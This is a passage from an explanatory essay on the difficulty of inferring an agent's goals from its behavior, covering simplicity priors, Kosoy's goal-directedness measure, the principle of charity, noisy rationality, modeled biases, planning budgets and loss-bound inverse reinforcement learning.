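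Suppose the true planner and reward function are the shortest explanation of a person's policy. A short procedure could then recover them by running every program of 10,000 bits in parallel until one reproduces the policy, and reading off its planner and reward function. The procedure takes only a few instructions to state, but there are 2^10,000 programs to run. There is also no general way to work out the right length in advance, because no algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* gives the standard proof. If a program could compute the complexity of every string, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. So a simple route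 from behavior to preferences could exist even though people have failed to find one for thousands of years.

### The choice of language and the size of the constants

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair takes a billion characters, and in that language the simplest explanation would be the right one. The definition of a c-reasonable language excludes such a language for any modest c, because converting the true pair into a degenerate one would raise its complexity enormously. Defining what else makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

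An object's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. The 2026 essay concludes from this that complexity is a property of the object itself. That is reasonable for increasingly long strings, since the constant matters less as they grow. For a single person's policy, though, the constant may be larger than the difference in complexity between the pairs we want to compare.

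The designer of the special language had to know the true pair beforehand, so the normative assumption is hidden in the language. People may rely on similar assumptions. They read one another's intentions easily and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann attribute to shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. An explanation that feels simple to us may be very long as a program, just as recognizing a face is easy for a person but was hard to program.

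A NeurIPS reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected to the size of the constants. The submitted version used a single constant C to limit the length in bits of several operations, and it assumed that describing the policy and the mistakes together takes over 5C bits more than describing the policy alone. The reviewer considered this a strong, unjustified assumption, suspected that the factor of 5 was there to make the proof work, and asked for an upper limit on C. In the invented example with 3,000 bits of mistakes, the assumption holds if C is 100 and fails if C is 1,000. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of why the mistakes should be complex convinced the reviewer, who raised the score. The published version replaces the assumption with Conjecture 9 but still gives no upper limit on c. The operations are simple, such as a loop or a change of sign, so a small c is plausible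 for an ordinary programming language.

### Would the same argument defeat physics?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the same argument would show that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, which few people believe. Physicists also explain one thing, the history of the universe, by two others, its initial conditions and the laws that act on them. This explanation has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty and the law a copy of the entire history, or the initial conditions could contain the entire history and the law do nothing. Both versions are only a few instructions longer than the shortest program for the history.

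Kokotajlo argues that the true laws and initial conditions may themselves be the shortest program for the history. The degenerate versions would then contain that program and be slightly longer. The same could be true of a person. In the invented figures, the true pair would take 9,980 bits and the indifferent pair 10,040, so a literal simplicity prior would favor the true pair. He doesn't claim this is the case, and he suspects Occam's razor is insufficient for other reasons. But he is right that the simplicity of the degenerate pairs doesn't defeat the razor unless something like Conjecture 9 is also true.

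*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, describes a hypothetical theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is needlessly complicated, but an engineer could use it and still get the right answers. Two reward functions that predict the same behavior are not interchangeable in this way, because a helper who maximizes one may act very differently from a helper who maximizes the other.

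Kokotajlo replies that physicists, too, sometimes need the right division between laws and conditions. To find out what would have happened if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet, we change the conditions and apply the same laws. If the law is merely a copy of history, the answer is that history would have gone on as before, and posting the codes looks harmless. The reply is fair, but physicists can see the same laws act on many different conditions and can set up new conditions in experiments. Someone watching an agent sees its planner act on only one reward function, and never sees that function directly.

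Simplicity can help us judge people's motives in ordinary cases. Kokotajlo's example is a person who says he cares about the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and to ineffective causes. We can suppose that he wants to help but a series of biases gets in the way, or that he wants other people to think he cares. Most of us would prefer the second explanation because it doesn't need the series of biases. But both explanations assume that he is broadly competent, which largely settles the planner, so we only need simplicity to choose between reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that simplicity is useful once assumptions like this are in place. For instance, if we already accept that embarrassment indicates a mistake, it is simpler to suppose that it does so in most cases than to decide each case separately.

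A simple assumption about the planner can also be a bad one. For example, the rule that people really want whatever they would seek after trying it is short and works well in many harmless cases. But a reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that someone who tried heroin would afterwards behave as though they wanted it. A system using this rule might infer that people want heroin and that not taking it is a mistake.

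### When the agent is a short program

The results about degenerate and reversed pairs apply to any policy, but the evidence for Conjecture 9 is all about humans. The route-finding program is a useful contrast because a search procedure and a short formula generate its whole policy, which covers every journey on the map. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search takes 2,000 bits, the formula takes 100, and no program shorter than 2,120 bits produces the same policy. The sensible pair, which minimizes time and tolls, then takes 2,100 bits, and the same pair with both signs reversed takes at most 2,130. The indifferent pair takes at most 2,160 bits, the greedy pair at most 2,210, and the anti-greedy pair at most 2,240.

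All five are within 140 bits of one another, so they are comparable by Armstrong and Mindermann's standard. Simplicity therefore does not separate them for this agent, whereas for a human, if the conjecture is right, the wrong pair is simpler than the true one by thousands of bits. Many current AI agents are trained neural networks, and nobody wrote a planner or a reward function into them in this form. It is not known whether their true pairs, if they have any, are close to the minimum complexity.

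A tie can also arise between two ordinary explanations. Suppose an AI agent takes path A at the fork, and the reward function R describes what its *principal* (the person or body whose goals it is supposed to serve) wants. The agent may share its principal's goal but plan badly, with reward function R and a planner that looks only one step ahead. Or it may plan well but have a different goal, looking two steps ahead with a reward function that equals R on the first step and zero on the second. Either way it compares only the first-step rewards, so the two explanations predict the same choices at any number of forks of this kind. They are also almost equally simple, because their programs differ by little more than the instruction to set later rewards to zero.

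## Judging goals by how well the agent achieves them

People often choose between such explanations by assuming that others are reasonably good at getting what they want. If someone keeps taking path A, people naturally guess that they prefer A. Philosophers have defended this as a principle of interpretation, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to formalize it. Combined with a preference for simple goals, the assumption excludes the degenerate explanations that simplicity alone allows. But an observer who relies on it will tend to mistake limited ability for an unusual goal.

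### Charity and the intentional stance

In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how anyone could begin to understand a completely unfamiliar language. What speakers say depends on both what they believe and what their words mean, and a listener can observe neither directly. In one of his examples, a ketch sails past and a friend calls it a handsome yawl. Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged the boat, or may use "yawl" for boats that other people call ketches. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they are probably using the word differently. Davidson's *principle of charity* is to interpret speakers as having mostly true and reasonable beliefs. He thought interpreters had no real alternative, because if a person seemed wrong about nearly everything, we would have little reason to think we had understood them.

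Daniel Dennett applied a similar idea to goals, and to animals and machines as well as people. Taking the *intentional stance* toward a system means working out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Describing the bear this way helps us anticipate what it might do as the climate changes. On Dennett's view, a system that we can reliably predict this way really does have beliefs and desires, and having them consists of nothing more.

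Dennett saw that the intentional stance could apply to everything. For example, one could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and succeeds. He answered that attributing this desire to the lectern adds nothing, since anyone can already predict that it will stay put.

The same problem arises with R_π, the reward function built from the policy itself. An agent with R_π never makes a mistake, so R_π is the most charitable explanation available, and charity alone cannot exclude it. But R_π takes as long to state as the behavior it is supposed to explain. A good explanation would attribute a goal that is short to state and that the agent achieves unusually well.

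### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program, mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behavior cannot reveal goals and takes the opposite position. The formula that shows most clearly how this might work appears in *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's plan for an AI that would identify its user and act on the user's goals. Let K(R) be the complexity of a reward function R in bits. The probability that the agent has R is then proportional to

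2^−K(R) / Pr(a random policy does at least as well by R as the agent's policy).

The top line is the simplicity prior. The bottom line favors goals that the agent achieves well, because it shrinks as fewer random policies match the agent. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a score in bits:

score(R) = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well by R) − K(R).

Suppose a goal takes 10 bits to describe, and only one in 2^50 random policies achieves it as well as the agent does. Then the goal scores 50 − 10 = 40. In the table, which uses invented numbers, n is the length in bits of the shortest description of the agent's policy.

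| Reward function | Random policies that do at least as well | Credit | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10-bit goal R | one in 2^50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| R_π, which lists the policy | one in 2^n | n | about n | about 0 |
| Zero for everything | all | 0 | a few bits | just below 0 |
| −R, the same goal reversed | nearly all | 0 | a little over 10 | about −10 |

Simplicity alone separated R and −R by only a few bits. Judging goals by how well the agent achieves them increases the gap to about 50 bits, because an agent that is exceptionally good at achieving R is exceptionally bad at achieving −R, and nearly any random policy would do better at −R. The assumption that agents broadly succeed is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

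Kosoy has called this formula a best guess after thinking about it briefly, and is more confident that something similar is correct.

### What counts as a random policy

The scores depend heavily on how we draw the random policies. The obvious method gives every sequence of actions the same probability, but a reader of *PreDCA* noticed that this can bring back the degenerate explanation. For example, an agent might make a million yes-or-no choices according to a policy with a 10,000-bit description. Describing R_π takes about 10,000 bits, while only one sequence in 2^1,000,000 matches the agent, so R_π scores about 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000.

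No other reward function can beat this by more than a few bits. Suppose one sequence in 2^m does at least as well as the agent by some reward function R. We could then describe the agent's policy by giving R, the level the agent reaches, and the policy's place in a list of all the sequences that do at least as well. This takes about K(R) + 1,000,000 − m bits. The policy's shortest description is 10,000 bits long, so m − K(R) can't be much above 990,000.

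The reply to this reader was to draw policies from a simplicity prior, as if writing programs by tossing a coin for each bit. The agent's own policy then turns up about once in 2^10,000 draws, and R_π scores about zero. But the 10-bit goal may now score about zero too. The program "find the best policy for R and follow it" is only slightly longer than R. If the prior ignores how much computation a program uses, random draws will produce this one fairly often, and it will achieve R at least as well as any agent.

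Kosoy's original definition dealt with this by charging for computation. The complexity C of a policy includes the length of its program, the memory it needs, and the logarithm of the time it takes to run the policy and to prepare it beforehand, for instance by training. Checkmate is easy to define, but a program that can force it against strong opponents in a reasonable time must be long, or must have had a lot of training. For a given reward function R, the agent's *goal-directed intelligence* is

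g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well by R) − C(R) − D,

where D is a charge for any peculiar beliefs about the world that the explanation attributes to the agent. Without D, an observer could explain any behavior by supposing that the agent expects a catastrophe if it does anything else. The agent's overall score is the highest g that any combination of reward function and beliefs achieves. With the charge for computation in place, a 10-bit goal can again score 40, provided that no affordable program shorter than about 50 bits does as well as the agent.

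In a later version, from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a policy's score can't be much higher than the policy's complexity. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. Changing the programming language changes the score by at most a constant, which may again be large.

### How a limited agent can look capable

Suppose an agent pursues a goal that takes 10 bits to describe but makes systematic errors, so that one random policy in 2^20 achieves the goal as well as it does. The true goal scores 20 − 10 = 10. A rival goal takes 30 bits to describe because it treats the agent's usual errors as things the agent wants. The agent achieves this goal much better, and only one random policy in 2^50 matches it. The rival scores 50 − 30 = 20, so the formula favors it by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. An observer using the formula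 would conclude that the agent is highly capable and has a different goal from its true one.

The rival scores higher because its description is 20 bits longer but it gains 30 bits of achievement. Systematic errors are especially likely to produce this result, because a short rule can describe a consistent bias, while a long list of unrelated slips takes many bits to write into a reward function. For the short-sighted agent at the fork, the rule is to set all later rewards to zero. An agent that is aligned but limited, and therefore most in need of help with its planning, would then look misaligned but capable.

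A different way of measuring success has the same weakness. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning that is closely related to noisy rationality. Roughly, it measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it noisily pursues some goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, suppose the short-sighted agent faces fifty equally important forks and takes the better path according to R at 42 of them. If we assume that it pursues R, the best-fitting amount of noise gives the better path a probability of 84 percent at each fork, and our predictions beat a coin toss by about 18 bits in total. If we assume instead that it cares only about first-step rewards, we predict every choice and gain the full 50 bits. The measure can be computed in practice, at least on small problems, but the observer has to choose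 suitable candidate goals. If R_π is among them, any deterministic policy counts as perfectly goal-directed.

Sometimes the agent does have an odd goal. If a chess program repeatedly reaches positions where it could checkmate in one move and then resigns, it is hard to believe that its goal is to win and it can't find the move.

Limited ability can also hide the more complicated parts of a goal. Another reader of *PreDCA* compared two reward functions that might describe a human's goals. One rewards happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain. The other rewards happiness as people would understand it if they were much wiser, which excludes keeping brains in vats to make them feel good. An ordinary person's behavior probably scores about equally well on both. If the chemical version takes 100 bits to specify and the wiser version takes 150, the formula favors the chemical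 version by a factor of 2^50. The person might care very much about the difference, but has never been capable enough for it to show in what they achieve.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy acknowledges a related difficulty with her plan to build an AI that pursues a person's goals better than the person does. She expects behavior to reveal a goal more or less perfectly only in the limit of ever higher scores, where the agent is already optimal and no longer needs help. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of the AI's better planning. She proposes giving the AI an advantage the person lacks, such as more computing power, so that its gains might outweigh those errors.

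The theory is unfinished even in the limit. Kosoy conjectured that two reward functions that share an ideal policy are equivalent in a technical sense, which allows for differences of scale and for small rewards that occur only a few times. She has since marked this version of the conjecture as false, though she thinks another might hold.

### Whether anything further decides

Dennett would question our assumption so far that the 10-bit goal is the true one and the 30-bit goal is a mistake. He held that two interpreters could attribute quite different beliefs and desires to the same person and both predict that person's behavior well, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them was right. Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation could fit all the evidence, but he thought this was no more troubling than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius.

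Davidson's comparison fits the rescaling of rewards well, but not the short-sighted agent. A helper who thinks that agent wants R will steer it to path B, while one who thinks it cares only about the first step will leave it alone. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes a more modest comparison, between human goals and the sun's center of mass. The sun's center of mass isn't perfectly well defined, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, yet astronomers use the concept without trouble. Human goals may be similarly imprecise and still useful. But the uncertainty about which particles to count changes the sun's center of mass only slightly, while the two interpretations of the short-sighted agent lead to conflicting advice.

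If behavior and charity together define an agent's goals, then improving its planning can change what it wants. Suppose an AI agent that looks one step ahead gets more computing time and starts looking two steps ahead, so it now takes path B for the 0.9. Most of us would say it has become better at pursuing R, but an observer who applied the measure before and after the change might conclude that it used to care only about immediate rewards and now cares about later ones too. A defender of the definition could reply that a full policy already includes what the agent would do with more time, or after someone had pointed out the 0.9. If it would then choose B, R explains more of the whole policy than the rival does. This is a good reply for agents whose limitations vary with their circumstances, but it doesn't help with an agent that would remain short-sighted in every state.

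Dennett's test of prediction also has limits when we know the goal. Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI maximizes a utility the observer can measure, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where it is observed. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and doctors then consider using it for patients who also take a drug that artificially improves their blood pressure. The observations fit both beliefs that would make the AI prefer the first treatment for these patients and beliefs that would make it prefer the second. With benefit measured from 0 to 1, the difference in expected benefit could be anywhere from 0.8 in favor of one treatment to 0.4 in favor of the other. In other cases the same assumptions rule out some decisions, so charity can still support useful predictions.

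Many people think instead that an agent's goal depends on how it produces its behavior. Suppose one programmer writes a program that stores R and searches one step ahead, and another writes a program that stores R with the later rewards set to zero and searches two steps ahead. The programs take the same path at every fork, so any measure that uses only the policy must assign them the same goal. But anyone who reads the code will see that the programmers gave them different goals. Ned Block made a similar point about intelligence in 1981. He imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list, much as the planner that is indifferent to reward looks up its actions. He argued that the machine would have no intelligence of its own.

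However, interpreting an agent's goals takes some charity even when we know its mechanism. Armstrong's agent with the two buttons had a fully known algorithm, and three accounts of its goals still fitted. The route-finding program stores a function that adds up time and tolls. We take that function to be something to be minimized because the search keeps its value low, but this assumes that the search succeeds at what it is for.

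Kosoy has moved somewhat toward considering an agent's internal mechanism. In the plan described in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the "policy" covers more than visible behavior, and she speculates that it might include part of a person's inner mental life. A measure that includes such internal processes could distinguish the two programs at the fork, because only one of them considers the second step before choosing.

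## Inferring human preferences with an assumed or learned model of planning

People usually agree about what other people want. If a man runs after a bus and misses it, nearly everyone at the stop concludes that he wanted to catch it, and he would say the same. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this agreement to shared normative assumptions.

The essay *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* argues that evolution has led people to judge one another's rationality, and their own, in much the same way. Their judgments are almost identical when compared with those of agents that make assumptions at random. The essay's example is a company that wants to remove clickbait from its feeds. Its programmers collect some examples, train a neural network to recognize how users engage with them, label the posts it finds, and repeat the process. Clickbait is roughly something that people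 click on and would rather not have seen, so every label is a judgment about what users want, which the programmers can only make by relying on their own assumptions. The method may well work, but the network may fail when new kinds of posts appear or when users differ from the programmers.

Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are correct, because people can agree on a mistake. But a program that infers preferences has to assume something, and researchers have tried assumptions of very different strengths.

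### Noisy rationality and the problem of scale

The most common assumption is noisy rationality. If an agent's rationality is 1/λ, the inverse of its noise, then it picks the better of two options with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−rationality × value gap)).

In the Boltzmann model of a choice between two options, the agent picks the better option with probability 0.88 whether its rationality is 2 and the value gap between the options is 1, or its rationality is 1 and the gap is 2. The agent's choices therefore determine only the product of its rationality and the value gap.

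*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) removes this ambiguity by fixing the size of the reward weights in advance. It studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players are noisily rational. Each payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the players' moves. To find the weights, the observer first uses the frequencies of the moves to calculate the weights divided by the noise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two features and the result is (3, 4), a vector of length 5. If we assume that the true weights have length 1, the noise must be 1/5 and the weights (0.6, 0.8). The method works as long as the players' behavior separates the effects of the features and isn't uniformly random.

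In simulated games with ten moves per player, five features and a true noise level of 2, the method recovered the weights from 10,000 observations with an average error of 0.12. A standard method that used the correct noise level had an error of 0.14. Its error rose to 0.50 when it assumed a noise level of 1, and to 1.04 when it assumed a noise level of 4. Nearly all of this error is in the scale of the weights, because halving a weight vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5 and doubling it moves it by 1.

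The true weights in these games had length 1, as the new method assumes. Virk and colleagues also tried assuming lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it. The estimated noise was then wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the weights remained accurate. The normalization is therefore a choice of units. This is harmless when a helper serves one person, but it matters when a helper has to weigh one person's interests against another's. Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee 88 percent of the time, Bob chooses coffee over tea 73 percent of the time, and they must share a pot. Ann may care twice as much as Bob, or they may care equally and Bob may be more careless. Normalizing both reward functions to the same length assumes the second explanation without evidence.

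Noisy rationality fails more seriously when people repeat the same mistake. For example, the one-step planner at the fork has reward function R but always takes path A. A noisily rational two-step planner with λ = 0.1 would take A about 0.25 percent of the time under R and 88 percent of the time under R'. If an observer assumes the two-step planner and compares only these two reward functions, each choice of A makes the observer more confident in R', which is the wrong answer. One choice favors R' by about 350 to 1, and three choices favor it by about 45 million to 1.

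A reader of *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* defended a similar approach. He argued that if we assume human values are simple and people are fairly good at satisfying them, the values we infer will be wrong but correlated with the true ones, and we can refine the model of rationality from there. The essay's author expected the results to be meaningless unless the model already distinguished taste from the effects of bias, though he was still looking for a way to test this. Whether the inferred values correlate with the true ones probably depends on the kind of mistake the agent makes. They will if the agent errs at random, but we will infer the wrong ranking for the agent at the fork.

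### Writing particular biases into the planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). A model could predict this person's behavior very well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans et al. propose building an explicit description of the person's bias into the planner and inferring the bias's strength together with the person's preferences.

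Their main example is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a person divides the value of a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum and then changes their mind when the day comes. A *sophisticated* agent foresees this reversal, unlike a *naive* one.

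In one scenario, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut store on the way. If she had wanted a donut all along, she would probably have gone to another branch of the same store that was closer to where she started. Her stop is also hard to explain if she wanted the cafe and had no bias. A naive agent who discounts hyperbolically would take this route and still stop, because she doesn't foresee the temptation. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she does foresee it, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut store.

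To illustrate what we can infer from Alice's walk, suppose a donut is worth 4 to her and k = 1. The nearer branch is 4 steps from her starting point, the other branch is 5, and the cafe is 7. She sets out for the cafe only if the cafe's value divided by 8 exceeds 4/5, so it must be worth more than 6.4. At the door of the donut store, she is two steps from the cafe and gives in only if the cafe's value divided by 3 is below 4, so it must be worth less than 12. Evans and colleagues' model gives a similar result, that she prefers the cafe but not by too much. The upper limit depends heavily on the strength of the bias, though. With k = 10, the cafe could be worth anything from 6.9 to 84.

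The program starts by assigning equal probability to combinations of preferences, noise, and type and strength of bias within fixed ranges, then updates those probabilities using the agent's actions. Over three walks, the agent chose the donut store twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that did not model the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the cafe visit only as noise.

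To check these inferences, they showed 120 people two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to rate possible explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. Participants rated the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it above a wish for variety, a taste for long walks, and a preference for donuts. This is evidence that the program's normative assumptions resemble people's, but it can't show that either is right about the agent. The program takes Alice's preferences to be the ones she has before discounting, so it treats the donut as a lapse. Someone else might say that she found out what she wanted when she smelled the donuts, and we can't settle this disagreement using the equation for hyperbolic discounting.

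The method also depends on having the right list of biases. Armstrong and Mindermann mention loss aversion, forgetfulness and "hundreds of others". If a bias is missing from the list, the program has to attribute its effects to something else in the model. For instance, if Alice went into the store only because its sign caught her eye, the program might infer that she has a larger k or a stronger taste for donuts.

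### Inferring how much a person plans

Many mistakes come from stopping planning too early. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the orange star is just as close but the route to it is harder to work out, the agent goes to the blue star. Limited search can explain this change, but noisy rationality can't, because a noisily rational planner chooses according to the values of the options, which are the same in both mazes. An observer who knows the agent's search limit could help it with a hint about its first move.

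Their method gives each agent a *budget*, the amount of planning it does before acting. The observer assumes that agents plan with a particular search procedure that can stop at any point and still return an answer, and infers the reward function together with each agent's typical budget. To do this, the observer adds up the probability of the agent's actions under every possible budget. This is practical because a search that looks 20 steps ahead also produces the results for 1 to 19 steps.

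The first test of the method used five simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method inferred these numbers almost perfectly, while a noisily rational model found no significant difference between the agents. The method also predicted 44 percent of the agents' next moves in unseen situations, compared with 20 percent for the noisily rational model and 16 percent for a model that always looked 20 steps ahead.

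These were ideal conditions, since the agents planned exactly as the method assumed. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to errors in the inferred values of the exits. Some of the prediction errors may instead come from randomness in the agents' choices, which no model could predict. But if Jacob and colleagues are right, the method inferred how far ahead the agents looked more accurately than it inferred their preferences.

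They also applied it to human chess games and to 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colors so that a listener can pick it out. In the color game, the budget is the number of times a player reasons about how the other will interpret or choose a description. The method matched or outperformed noisy rationality on all of these tasks, and the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill and the difficulty of the task. Both games are good tests of a planning model because we largely know the players' goals. Chess players want to win, and speakers in the color game are assigned a color to describe. Results from these games are weaker evidence of how well the method would work for people whose goals are unknown.

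The method relies heavily on the assumption that everyone in the group has the same reward function. Suppose one person at the fork takes path A and another takes path B. If they share a reward function and each looks either one or two steps ahead, that function can't be R', because both kinds of planner would take A under R'. It could be R, under which a one-step planner takes A and a two-step planner takes B. But if the second person just likes B more, the observer would mistake a difference in taste for a difference in planning.

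Researchers might derive the planner from a general theory instead of choosing a search procedure. Some regard biases as the best use of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved, which could suggest which planners to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they clearly don't, since people use contraception, for example.

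### Learning the planner

An observer can try to learn the planner from examples in which the reward function is already known. In a 2019 paper, Rohin Shah and three co-authors explored learning biases instead of assuming them. At the fork, an experimenter could pay the agent 0.3 for the first step of path A and 0.9 for the second step of path B. If the agent wants money and still takes A, it has probably looked only one step ahead. The experimenter can repeat this with other payments, fit a planner to the results, and use that planner to infer what the agent wants when nobody is paying it.

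Known rewards exclude many of the pairs that behavior alone leaves open. An indifferent planner is ruled out if the agent responds to the payments. A planner with its sign reversed would usually choose the path that pays less. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the experimenter assumes that the payments are the agent's rewards, and the theorem's observer has no such assumption. The assumption is only approximately true in a laboratory. A participant may also want to finish quickly, please the experimenter, or avoid looking greedy, and the learned planner will represent the effects of these wishes as mistakes.

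The method also works only if the agent plans the same way outside the laboratory. Someone who plans carefully for a small payment may plan badly when frightened or tired. Even within the laboratory, the experimenter can try only a few of the possible reward functions. The learned planner's predictions of what the agent would do under the rest depend on the kind of model the experimenter fits.

When no rewards are known, the observer can start with a noisily rational planner and let it change to fit the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 conference submission, then anonymous, that did this using a planner with many adjustable parameters. The planner adapted to a systematically irrational agent, and they call it "a promising first try". This approach assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality, which is weaker than assuming that it is noisily rational. But many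 planner-reward pairs will still fit the agent's behavior, and the training procedure may select one because it is easy to reach from the starting point. At the fork, for example, the procedure could explain a steady preference for A by shortening the planner's horizon or by lowering the reward for B, and nothing in the agent's choices favors the first explanation.

### Limiting the loss instead of describing the mistakes

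In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only an upper limit on how much each person loses through bad planning, instead of modeling the planner. They keep every reward function under which the person's loss stays within that limit. When several people share the same goal, a reward function must satisfy everyone's limit, so adding a person can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

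Suppose a person at the fork takes path A and we assume that this loses them at most 0.7. Then B can be worth at most 0.7 more than A. If another person takes B and loses at most 0.1, then B can be worth at most 0.1 less than A. Between them, the two people limit the difference to the range from −0.1 to 0.7, and nobody has had to say why the first person chose badly. R, under which B is worth 0.6 more, is in this range. (Kim and colleagues scale all reward functions to the same total, so their limits would be in different units.)

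This approach can provably recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody in the group is close to optimal, as long as the group's members together know enough of the environment. In one experiment, simulated people crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals usable as shortcuts. Anyone who didn't know about a portal walked as if it weren't there. In one version, the first person knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, while in the other, each person knew a single, different portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the inferred reward function, so lower is better.

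| | With 1 person | With 20 people |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, limits on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, noisy rationality | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, limits on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, noisy rationality | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each person knows only one portal, 19 out of 20 people ignore any given portal, so a noisily rational model fit to their combined behavior assigns the portals little value. The limits apply to each person separately, so the one person who uses a portal is still evidence of its value. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern after fine-tuning a small language model on demonstrations of arithmetic with five software tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. The resulting model rated the best response above one with at most one mistake 70 percent of the time on average. With noisy rationality, it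 did so 32 percent of the time, worse than the 50 percent expected from a model that rates everything equally.

The weakness of this approach is that we have to choose the limit. If we had assumed that the person who took A lost at most 0.5, we would have excluded R, the true reward function. To choose a large enough limit, we need some idea of how badly people plan, which is what we didn't know in the first place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results. But checking how well the reward function predicts or improves behavior requires its own standard of success.

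Even a correct model of the demonstrators' planning limits doesn't rule out a reward function that gives the same reward for everything. The method therefore selects the reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. This is a reasonable way to rule out indifference, but it adds another normative assumption.

### What a wrong model of planning costs

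How much harm a wrong model does depends on where it is wrong. Suppose a person chooses as a noisily rational planner with λ = 0.1 would, except that 1 percent of the time their attention lapses and they take the other option. An observer who doesn't know about the lapses infers each value gap from how often the person chooses the better option. If the true gap is 0.1, the observer infers 0.098, which is close to the true value. If the true gap is 1, the person chooses the worse option about 1 percent of the time, almost always because of a lapse, and the observer infers a gap of only 0.46, the same as they would infer if the true gap were 4.

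So a 1 percent error in describing behavior barely affects the estimate of a weak preference but can make the observer miss almost all of a strong one. Suppose the weak preference is for tea over coffee, and the strong one is for waiting at the curb over walking into traffic. The observer would conclude that the second matters about five times as much as the first, when it matters forty times as much. A helper that relied on these figures would accept far too much danger from traffic to get someone the drink they prefer. The observer could avoid this by including a lapse rate in the planner, but only if it thought to do so.

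Other errors in the assumed planning model do no harm until the environment changes. Suppose an agent has reward function R but gives second-step rewards half their weight, while the observer assumes that it gives them full weight. The observer will infer a reward of 0.45 for B's second step instead of 0.9. This doesn't change the predictions at the original fork, so testing the model there wouldn't reveal the error. Now suppose a helper relying on the inferred rewards can immediately give the agent either B's second-step reward or another one worth 0.6. The helper will choose the one worth 0.6, and the agent will lose 0.3.

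More data won't necessarily correct errors caused by a wrong assumption about planning. Kim and colleagues prove that for some sets of demonstrations, limits on loss recover the right reward functions as precisely as one likes, but a noisily rational model always infers a reward function that is wrong by at least some fixed amount.

Observing decisions made under uncertainty can make the inference depend less on perfect planning. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how people trade off one type of mistake against the other when they make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. A doctor, for example, may treat a healthy patient or fail to treat a sick one. If missing an illness is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of illness is above 20 percent. An observer who sees only patients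 with a 1 percent or a 99 percent probability will learn very little, because almost any doctor would make the same decisions. Patients in between reveal the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes the trade-off easier to identify, and that uncertain decisions let an observer identify it exactly even for some people who decide suboptimally. But the observer still needs to know how the doctor's beliefs relate to the facts. A doctor who treats patients with a 10 percent probability of illness may be especially worried about missing an illness, or may have overestimated the risk.

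### Preference labels for training language models

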